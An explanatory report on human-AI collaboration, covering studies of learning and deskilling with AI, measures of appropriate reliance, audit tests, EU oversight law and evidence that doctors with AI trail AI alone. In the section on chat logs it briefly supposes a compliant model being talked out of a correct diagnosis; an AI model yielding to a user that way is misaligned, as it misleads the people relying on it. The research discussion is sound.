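Failing to learn a skill and losing one require different evidence. To show that beginners failed to learn, researchers have to compare people who practised with and without AI, and test both groups without AI. To show that experts lost a skill, they have to test the same people before they start using AI and again some time after they stop. If the experts soon do as well as before, they had not lost the skill.

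### Beginners who get answers learn less

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 per cent of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A third group had only textbooks and notes.

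During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48 per cent and GPT Tutor by 127 per cent. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17 per cent lower than students who had never had the AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but the researchers claim no other benefit for it on the later test, despite the gain in practice. The hints may not be the only reason GPT Tutor did better than GPT Base, since it also included teachers' input.

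In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among working programmers. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

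The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent. The gap was largest on debugging. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned to debug. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

Anthropic, which ran the study, also published times and scores for the different ways people used the assistant:

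| How people worked | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated more and more | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
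| Had no AI | – | about 25 | 67% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts learned about as much as people without AI and took slightly less time. The 86 per cent figure comes from only two people. Participants chose how to work, so stronger programmers may have chosen the better ways. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what anyone would know a month later.

Later work is consistent with this. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people and also measured how often they gave up. In the best-controlled experiment, people did three easy fraction problems alone, then eleven more with or without GPT-5, and finally three without it. On the last three, people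 who had had access to GPT-5 solved 71 per cent and the others solved 77 per cent. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent.

People who had been given access to the AI also skipped more of the reading questions, 8 per cent against 1 per cent, although a wrong answer carried no penalty. For fractions, the best-controlled experiment found a smaller difference, 10 per cent against 7 per cent, which could be due to chance.

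Most of the harm in that experiment fell on people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints. The way they used the AI may not explain this difference, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems. People who said they had not used the AI at all solved 89 per cent, 12 points more than the control group, although both had worked in much the same way. The people who chose not to use the AI were probably more able or more motivated in ways that the easy problems did not reveal.

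Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning and tested people immediately, so the gap may combine a temporary reaction to losing the AI with a lasting effect of too little practice. Shen and Tamkin's experiment is better evidence of a failure to learn, because no participant knew Trio at the start and the quiz covered what they had just used.

### Do experts lose what they know?

The study most often cited on lost skill concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days but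 not on others. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors still did almost half of their examinations in the later period (648 of 1,382) without AI. It seems more likely that they had come to expect the AI's marks and searched the screen less widely even when the AI was off. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) mentions an earlier study in which doctors' eyes moved less when detection software was running.

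The fall in detection may also have had nothing to do with the AI. The study compared two periods, and the patients differed somewhat between them. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou points out that they did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. If the clinics were busier that winter, detection might have fallen even without the AI.

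*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test of lasting loss. In Norway, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
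|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the period with the AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 falls below that interval, so the Norwegian results make a lasting loss of that size unlikely, although the two studies counted different types of growth. The AI also never helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more growths, and they may have largely ignored it. Some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and the group's growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill.

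Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. That fits both studies but not a third they cite, in which Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection over three years of AI use. However, the doctors' growing experience could again have hidden a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI detection later did better on their own, but the study included only six doctors.

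The evidence that beginners learn less when given answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that experts lose skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise treats the Polish result as an early signal. Spotting growths on a screen also differs from working out why a patient's sodium is falling, and none of these colonoscopy studies tested that kind of reasoning.

### Learning from an AI that asks questions

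An AI can also help people learn to reason. Gousopoulos (2026), in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, studied 270 secondary students who had to decide how a community should respond to climate change. One group investigated the question with an AI that pressed them for evidence, raised objections and refused to make the decision for them. A second group did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help. A third had ordinary lessons on the same material.

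Before and after the lessons, each student completed worksheets on seven steps, from defining the problem to monitoring the result. Scorers gave each step one to four points, for a total between 7 and 28. The AI group gained 5.99 points on average, the group that investigated without AI 4.63, and the group with ordinary lessons 2.59. So the investigation accounts for about 60 per cent of the AI group's advantage over ordinary lessons, and the AI for the rest. Within the AI group, students who more often checked the AI's claims against the sources gained more, but this may be because keener students both check more and improve more.

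None of the 1,890 step ratings fell between the first worksheet and the second, though some should have fallen by chance. The scorers may have known which worksheets came later and expected them to be better. Gousopoulos also assigned whole classes to the groups, so a good teacher could explain part of a group's gain, and only the AI students had a lesson on checking AI claims. The study suggests that an AI that asks questions can help, but it is weak evidence of how much.

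### AIRIS: when to hand work back

If an AI's answers are sometimes harmless and sometimes take away practice that people need, someone has to notice when they start to do the latter. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, propose a procedure for this called AIRIS. It lets people delegate routine work freely and calls for intervention only when they start to delegate thinking they need to practise. A teacher, software or the person herself could carry out its three steps: detect, diagnose and act.

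To detect a problem, AIRIS looks for three signs:

- The person's confidence no longer matches what she can do alone, as measured by short questions that she answers without AI.
- She regularly consults the AI before putting any idea of her own into words.
- She goes from the AI's answer to the finished work without stopping to check it.

The next step in the diagnosis is to identify the process behind the sign. Kuhn and colleagues describe seven such processes, including a habit of asking the AI earlier and earlier, a growing reluctance to make an effort, and confidence based on how easy the answer is to read. They also predict that errors will rise sharply when the person's engagement and the AI's reliability are both too low for the task, because neither makes up for the other.

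The action is one or more of five "operators", each of which gives part of the work back. For the doctor, they might mean:

| Operator | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| Anticipate | Writes down a likely cause and her reasons before she opens the chat |
| Interrogate | Asks the model to test her explanation against others |
| Reflect | Says how sure she is, then checks the model's main claim in the chart |
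| Integrate | Plots the sodium results against the dates of the diuretic and the drip, and resolves any conflict with the answer |
| Synthesize | Explains the conclusion to a colleague in her own words |

Suppose that for ten patients in a row, the doctor asks the hospital's software for the cause before writing anything herself. The software classifies this as a habit of asking too early, and for the next patient it asks her to list possible causes first. It stops asking once she is making lists unprompted again. The number ten is made up, because AIRIS does not specify how many times is too many.

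Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works. Kuhn and colleagues offer the seven processes as hypotheses and set out six propositions for others to test. Some of their evidence supports parts of it. They describe an experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which people used a predictive decision aid over many rounds and overruled its mistakes less and less. After the researchers removed the aid, these people did worse than people who had never had it. But those who happened to see the aid fail early relied on it less and did no worse after it was removed. If that holds for language models, a more reliable model may protect its users less, because they are less likely to see it fail early.

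The signs in a doctor's logs are as easy to misread as gaps in her notes, since an expert may need only seconds to see that an answer is right. The short questions she answers without AI are the most informative because they test what she can do, but they take up her time. Kuhn and colleagues also worry that people could come to depend on software that tells them when to think. They prefer a coach that shows the doctor the signs and lets her decide how to respond.

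### What practice costs

The simplest way to keep a skill is to use it without AI. The doctor could regularly work through a case alone, preferably an old one whose outcome is known, so that a mistake harms nobody. This practice takes time that the hospital could spend on current patients, and it also requires feedback. The Polish doctors had plenty of unaided practice, but a doctor who overlooks a growth usually doesn't find out.

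Tutoring modes let people practise during real work. Anthropic lists Claude Code's Learning mode and ChatGPT's Study Mode as examples. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people in the three groups that learned well took 13 to 23 per cent longer than people who had the AI write everything. A good tutor may also need material from teachers, as GPT Tutor did. Experts with routine questions will find the hints a nuisance, so these modes suit trainees better than experts, except when an expert faces an unfamiliar problem.

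A doctor and an AI model can also take turns drafting. The doctor would write the assessment for one patient and have the model criticise it, then criticise the model's draft for the next. None of these experiments tested rotation. The closest evidence is a study by Pi and colleagues, cited by Kuhn and colleagues, in which learners who looked for their own errors before getting the AI's feedback learned more than those whose errors the AI pointed out. With rotation, about half the assessments would take longer and some might be worse. If busy doctors could choose, they would probably draft the easy cases themselves and give the AI the hard ones, so a rota should decide who drafts.

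Teams can reduce how much each member has to work out by agreeing on shared conventions. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) links incomplete checking to developers losing their understanding of their own code, but finds that shared team conventions offer another way to understand it. Once agreed on, conventions take little effort and make unfamiliar work easier to read. Work that follows them can still be wrong, however, such as a wrong diagnosis written in the hospital's template.

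### Which skills can people let go?

People have often been right to let tools replace their skills, as engineers did when calculators replaced the slide rule. If an AI can reliably do part of an inquiry, a doctor who practises that part by hand may be wasting time that could be spent with patients.

Liu and colleagues answer that students who never master fractions can't go on to algebra, even though fractions might seem like a job for a calculator. That is a good reason to make children practise, but it doesn't show that adults must keep practising every skill they learned. For an adult, the better test is whether she would notice a wrong result without the skill, or could easily get someone else to check it. By that test, the doctor can forget how to convert units by hand, because the laboratory can check the conversion, but she has to keep practising recognising a cause that fits the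 dates badly, because nobody else might think to ask about it.

Leading an inquiry therefore requires some skills and leaves others free to go:

| What she keeps | What she has to practise | What she can let go |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Noticing what doesn't fit, such as a month-old drug and a three-day fall | Searching the records for dates |
| The standard of evidence | Knowing which results would count against each cause | Remembering exact cut-offs |
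| The weighing | Judging the evidence in cases whose outcome she later learns | Arithmetic and collecting papers |
| The endorsement | Explaining the conclusion with the page closed | Drafting and polishing the note |
| The power to reopen | Tracing a failure back to the step that caused it | Keeping the log |

The last row deserves the most attention, because tracing a failure is the medical equivalent of debugging, the skill on which Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind. Anthropic expects that remembering exact command syntax will matter less, but that people who supervise AI will still need to debug, read code and understand its concepts. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed developers, who said they found and fixed bugs about as often with AI as without it. They also said that with AI they less often stepped through code line by line or read documentation,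 and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do.

Not everyone needs every skill. The food safety analyst can ask a microbiologist about bacterial strains, and a hospital needs only some of its doctors to be able to work out a difficult sodium case unaided. But those doctors learned on easy cases, which are the ones a hospital will most readily give to an AI. If trainees stop working through easy cases, patients may do well for years while the hospital runs out of doctors who can solve the difficult ones. To prevent that, the hospital has to let trainees handle some cases more slowly than the AI would, and give senior doctors time to check the trainees' work.

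## Measuring whether the person still leads

A hospital that pays for this practice will want to know whether its doctors still lead their inquiries. It can't tell from how often they agree with the AI or how often they turn out to be right, though both are easy to count. A doctor who always agrees may have checked every answer or none of them. Their accuracy goes up when the hospital buys a better model, even if the doctors have stopped thinking.

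Researchers have the same difficulty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Someone who can tell good advice from bad may score no better on either measure than someone who just has a good adviser.

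### Two ratios for disagreements

The usual remedy is to look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios for these cases in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023):

- *Relative AI reliance*, here called *a*: of the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
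- *Relative self-reliance*, here called *s*: of the cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

A doctor who copies every answer from the AI has an *a* of 1 and an *s* of 0, and one who ignores the AI has an *a* of 0 and an *s* of 1. A doctor who switches to the AI's answer in a random 80 per cent of disagreements has an *a* of 0.8 and an *s* of 0.2. Random switching always makes the two add up to 1, so the amount by which *a* + *s* exceeds 1 measures how well a person can tell good advice from bad.

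People sometimes fail even that test. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports an average *a* of 0.306 and *s* of 0.666 for non-experts judging art, and 0.100 and 0.851 in a professional dermatology task. Both pairs add up to slightly less than 1, which means that participants switched from right answers to wrong ones about as readily as from wrong to right. The researchers had planted the misleading advice, so people might do better with an ordinary model's mistakes.

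An auditor should ask for the two ratios separately, because a combined score can improve even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent) than without them (40.0 per cent). They seem to have become more willing to follow advice of any kind, which raises the overall rate whenever most of the advice is right.

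Both ratios require the answer a person gave before seeing the AI's, which is why 20 of the 22 experiments in the review made people answer first. A hospital that normally shows the AI's answer first can't calculate the ratios from its records and would have to run a separate test. Asking for a first answer also makes people think, so the test may make their everyday work look better than it is.

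### When the pair does better than the AI alone

Suppose a doctor is right in 70 per cent of cases, and her errors are independent of the AI's, so the AI is equally accurate on the cases she gets right and the cases she gets wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases with two different AIs.

| | AI right 85% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 595 | 665 |
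| Only the doctor right | 105 | 35 |
| Only the AI right | 255 | 285 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 15 |

With the first AI, the number of cases the pair gets right is

595 + 255*a* + 105*s*.

If *a* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.3, the total is 595 + 204 + 31.5, or about 830. The doctor alone would get 700 right, so the AI has helped her a great deal. But the AI alone would get 850 right, so the hospital would have done slightly better using only the AI.

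The AI's 850 consists of the 595 cases that both get right and the 255 that only the AI gets right. The pair therefore does better than the AI alone when

595 + 255*a* + 105*s* > 595 + 255,

which simplifies to

*s* > (255/105)(1 − *a*).

The doctor has to save more right answers by holding firm than she loses by failing to switch. With an *a* of 0.8 she loses 51, so she has to hold firm in at least 52 of the 105 cases where only she is right, which takes an *s* of about 0.49. If *a* is below 0.59, no value of *s* is high enough.

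The factor 255/105, about 2.4, is the AI's odds of being right (85 to 15) divided by the doctor's (70 to 30). It rises steeply as the AI improves, reaching 285/35, or about 8.1, for an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time. A doctor with an *a* of 0.8 would then lose 57 right answers by failing to switch, and could save at most 35 by keeping her own answer when the AI is wrong. Even if she never gave up a right answer, she would need an *a* of about 0.88 to match the AI. With an *s* of 0.3, she would need an *a* of about 0.96.

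The calculation assumes that the doctor always ends with either her own first answer or the AI's, so the pair never spoils a case that both got right or fixes one that both got wrong. Both can happen in real conversations, and Raees and Papangelis list them among the outcomes that the two ratios leave out. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a person and an AI exchanging information may also reach an answer that neither proposed at first, as the doctor and her model did when they concluded that the drug and the drip might be acting together. With the first AI, the pair would have to fix 20 of the 45 cases that both got wrong to reach 850.

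The assumption that the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent is also doubtful, because cases that are hard for the doctor are often hard for the AI too. If both were wrong in 100 cases instead of 45, with the same overall accuracy, only the AI would be right in 200 cases and only the doctor in 50. The factor would rise from 2.4 to 4. The values of *a* and *s* may also change when the hospital buys a better AI, because doctors may check it less.

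A person and an AI achieve *complementarity* when they do better together than either does alone. Ferrario and colleagues warn against making it the only test. Two poor decision makers can achieve it while still performing poorly together. A good overall result can also hide a group of patients for whom the pair does worse. Complementarity can be measured only once the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about the patient in front of her. An update to the model may also make the old result obsolete.

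### What the ratios miss

Both ratios assess the person's answer but not whether the question was the right one. Suppose the AI frames the problem as which of the patient's drugs is lowering the sodium. The doctor first suspects an antidepressant, then switches to the diuretic. If the hospital's reviewers later agree that the diuretic was the most likely of the drugs, her switch counts as a success and raises her *a*, even though the cause may have been the drip, which nobody asked about.

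The ratios also don't measure a person's standard of evidence. One doctor switches to the AI's answer because a urine test gave the result she had predicted if the AI was right. Another switches because the reply sounded sure. Over a year they could have identical ratios, although only the first decides what counts as enough evidence. A recommendation can also lower that standard, as it did in Benk and Miller's experiment, and we could not tell from *a* and *s* who had set it.

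In many inquiries, people also never learn the correct answer. The food safety analyst may not find out whether the hummus was the source, so he can't sort his cases into the four groups. Benchmarks such as HumanAgencyBench, which scores how well models support their users' agency, can't replace this sorting because they test the model's replies, not what a person does with them.

### Tests that cover the whole inquiry

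The easiest test to add is to ask for reasons without the AI. A colleague picks one of the doctor's recent cases, closes the page and asks why she ruled out the other causes and what result would have changed her mind. She may have memorised a fluent answer, so the colleague should also change a fact, for example by asking what she would have concluded if the drip had started two days later. She can answer if she weighed the dates, but will probably struggle if she only remembers the AI's output. Whoever scores the answers should know the case but not the AI's view of it, or they may mark her on how closely she matches it.

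Taking the AI away for a sample of cases tests whether a doctor can still do the work without it. As in the studies of lost skill, the hospital should compare her results with her own earlier ones or with those of similar doctors who don't use the AI, and it should wait a while before testing. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) offers another useful measure, which is the number of cases people think they got right minus the number they actually got right. A doctor who thinks she got 18 of 20 right but got 12 has a score of 6, and is unlikely to ask for help when she needs it.

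Planted errors are necessary because a good AI makes too few mistakes of its own. With the AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, the doctor is right and the AI wrong in only 35 of 1,000 cases. If she kept her own answer in 30 per cent of those, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her *s* would run from about 0.15 to 0.45. A hospital could need years to collect enough cases to tell whether a new design had helped.

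A test has to mix the AI's errors with good advice, because a test with only errors would give high scores to people who distrust everything. In the art task from *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, misleading advice on five items cut correct answers from 51.2 to 34.0 per cent. The people who resisted it best tended to do worse on the 19 items where the AI was right (a rank correlation of −0.42).

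Planted errors also work for longer documents. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged whether AI-written plans and drafts contained errors, which only some of them did. Judgments counted as wrong if people rejected a sound draft or accepted a faulty one. A forcing step called Assumptions was meant to make people more careful, but with it their odds of judging correctly were less than half what they were without any forcing step. Without planted errors, the designers could easily have kept the Assumptions step.

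Some errors should lie outside the conclusion, so that the test measures whether the person leads the reasoning and not just whether they proofread the answer. The tester might delete the drip from an otherwise accurate list of causes, or word the question so that it assumes a drug is to blame. The difficulty of the test also depends on the cases chosen. The students whom Jones and colleagues tested gave way far more readily when they were unsure, so a single value of *s* can hide two very different habits. A hospital should run these tests on old cases with known outcomes, never in a current patient's chart, and tell its staff that it runs them.

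Finally, there should be a record of every change to the framing, meaning the question, the standard of evidence or the list of options. For each change, it should show the old and new versions, who proposed the change, and whether the person had already seen the AI's conclusion. The Research State that Zheng and colleagues proposed could hold this record. Counting the person's changes would be a mistake, since a good question may need none, and people would soon learn to make trivial ones. A better method is to take inquiries where reviewers later decided that the first question was wrong, and find out who noticed and when.

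### What 250,000 conversations can tell us

All these tests take staff time, while chat logs already exist in large numbers. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 249,834 Claude.ai conversations, chosen at random from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic ran the analysis with its own tool, Clio, and gave the researchers only grouped results. An AI model labelled each conversation on 17 features, such as the stakes of the task, how the user treated the output, and how much control the user kept.

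The results seem encouraging at first. The model labelled 72 per cent of conversations "human leads, AI assists", and only 18 per cent as ones where the AI worked with little or no human input. Where the model could assess a task's stakes, it rated 56 per cent of conversations at least "consequential", meaning that mistakes would affect outsiders or be hard to undo. Users most often adapted the output to their needs. They used it unchanged in 21 per cent of conversations on the most trivial tasks and 13 per cent of those on the most serious.

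About half of the conversations contained friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and in 79 per cent of those the user tried to correct it. Of the conversations in which users challenged the model's reasoning, 81.5 per cent had a productive outcome.

But the 72 per cent measures whether the AI needed human input, not whether the person kept charge of the inquiry. The labels come from the Human Agency Scale, and the instruction for "human leads" was "AI agent requires human input to successfully complete the task". The doctor's first conversation would fit that description, because the model needed her to paste in the lab results. So would most requests for personal medical advice, since only the user knows the symptoms. The study found little AI autonomy in those requests (4.9 per cent). Other results from the same conversations suggest that users had less control. Most users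 gave vague, high-level goals, and in 41 per cent of conversations users asked for the whole output at once.

The check on the labels was also limited. For each feature, the researchers hand-labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared their labels with the model's. At first, the labels agreed 56 per cent of the time. The researchers then rewrote the model's instructions until its labels fully matched theirs on the same ten conversations, which doesn't show how well the instructions work on others. They could not check any labels on the Claude conversations, and they expect that the model mislabelled some.

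Even perfect labels would not always show whether users are still judging the output for themselves. On the most serious tasks, users reworked and criticised the output less than on consequential ones, and asked for explanations more often. Shao and colleagues first interpret this as the closest scrutiny of all, and later as a possible weakening of oversight where it matters most. Both interpretations are plausible, and we can't tell from the logs which is right, because a request for an explanation looks the same whether the user is testing the answer or giving up on judging it.

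Logs don't show what the user believed before opening the chat, what they checked elsewhere, what they did with the answer afterwards, or which questions should have come up but didn't. They also rarely show whether the answer was right, so a doctor who talked a compliant model out of a correct diagnosis might well be counted as having had productive friction. This sample left out agentic products such as Claude Code, where people hand over more of the work. A hospital that can link its logs to patients' outcomes and then talk to the doctors could learn more from 200 of its own conversations.

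### Why it isn't enough to ask people

People misjudge even plainer facts about working with AI than whether they still lead, so the doctor's own answer to that question may be wrong. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how long people expect small tasks to take. One group of 401 people predicted the times for 24 tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Another 836 people did some of the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran.

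People predicted that AI would save them 68.5 seconds per task. Overall, those who used it were not significantly faster than those who worked alone. Predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than people had predicted. Yu and colleagues call this the *speedup illusion*. The illusion was largest on a logic problem, where people expected AI to save over two minutes but it added nearly two, mostly spent reading a long and confusing answer.

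People with AI found the work easier, scoring 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale of effort, and Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saved effort for saved time. Someone could similarly mistake an inquiry that went smoothly for one she had directed.

That last step is an analogy, since the study measured time, not control. The study compared one group's forecasts with another group's results, so it doesn't show that people misremember what they have just done. The tasks all took under five minutes. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder ones, and it may save far more on larger jobs.

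*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI with how often they followed it. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the AI. A survey is therefore a poor measure of whether doctors lead, though it is still useful for finding out whether they resent a forcing step or feel rushed.

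### What EU law will ask for

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, their design must let people oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider, usually the company that makes the system, must either build in the means of oversight or specify what the organisation using it should put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

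- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

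These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Older guidance may give outdated dates. For example, the guide to Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers to the text of June 2024.

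Article 14 sets out what the overseer must be able to do, but not what she must do. The doctor in the first conversation could have rejected the diagnosis, but knowing about automation bias would not have led her to add the drip to her list. Even a course on judging AI output did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from planted errors. The article also doesn't require a person to set the question or the standard of evidence. That is reasonable for a safety law that also covers AI in lifts and toys, but it means a hospital could comply fully while its doctors led none of the reasoning.

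### An audit checklist

An auditor shouldn't average the results of these checks. If people never notice a wrong question or a missing option, the AI is leading the inquiry, no matter how accurate the answers they reach together are.

1. Write down the task, the users and the version of the model. Repeat the audit after a major update.
2. Have people record their own answers before they see the AI's. Report *a* and *s* separately, with the number of cases behind each, and check that they add up to clearly more than 1.
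3. Compare the pair with the person alone and with the AI alone, for each important type of case as well as overall.
4. Plant errors in old cases, mixed with sound advice. Include a missing option and a misleading question.
5. Ask people to explain recent decisions with the AI's output closed, to name a result that would have changed their minds, and to say what they would have concluded if one fact had been different.
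6. Take the AI away for a sample of cases, and compare the results with those from before it arrived.
7. Take some inquiries that began with the wrong question. Find out who noticed, and whether they had already read the AI's conclusion.
8. Look at what happened the last few times someone overrode the AI. Did they have the time and authority to do it, and did anyone penalise them for it?
9. Use surveys to learn how the work feels, and logs to choose which cases to examine. Don't accept either as proof that people lead.

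## When the AI is the better reasoner

An audit may show that the AI does better alone than with the doctor, even after every update, and that she is usually wrong when she overrules it. Her patients would then do better if she signed whatever it recommended. The hospital would be paying for practice time, planted errors and a rule that she answer first, all to keep someone in charge who adds mistakes. This objection is harder to answer than the complaint that people stop thinking, because the doctor is still thinking and her patients are worse off for it.

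### What the final say costs

The broadest evidence comes from experiments with AI that is now out of date. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the human–AI systems, the person made the final decision. The table gives the average differences, in standard deviations.

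| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

The AI usually helped people, but where the AI was better than the person, the pair did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

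Results varied widely around the average. The losses came from tasks where people chose between fixed options, while tasks where they created something showed a small gain that could be due to chance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis, found that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Pairs tended to beat their better member when people got both explanations and outcomes, and to do worse than that member when people got explanations alone. This is a correlation across studies, so other differences between the studies may explain it.

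Early trials with language models strengthened the objection. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour for up to six written cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Their median score was 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, using a prompt that the researchers had refined. Some of its lead over the physicians may therefore reflect the researchers' skill at prompting, in which the physicians had no training.

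Stronger models have since helped doctors more, but doctors using them still do worse than the AI alone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. Those without AI had the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2 per cent of the time. The others answered first, then could revise after seeing a suggestion from GPT-5, and reached 57.5 per cent. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1 per cent.

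These doctors gave far more wrong answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In 178 cases they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and they left 93 of those uncorrected. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. These doctors would have done better by following the AI more often, even though experiments with planted errors make overreliance look like the main danger.

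*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The 2026 version of the paper includes a randomised study of 101 physicians, who wrote treatment plans with and without GPT-5.4. The physicians wrote better plans with the AI, but still scored below leading models working alone and often left out good recommendations that were in the chat. Their plans combined with all of the AI's recommendations would have scored higher than either the plans or the AI's replies alone, so the physicians did contribute something the AI had missed. The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the physicians and the models, because physicians lost marks for not writing down obvious steps.

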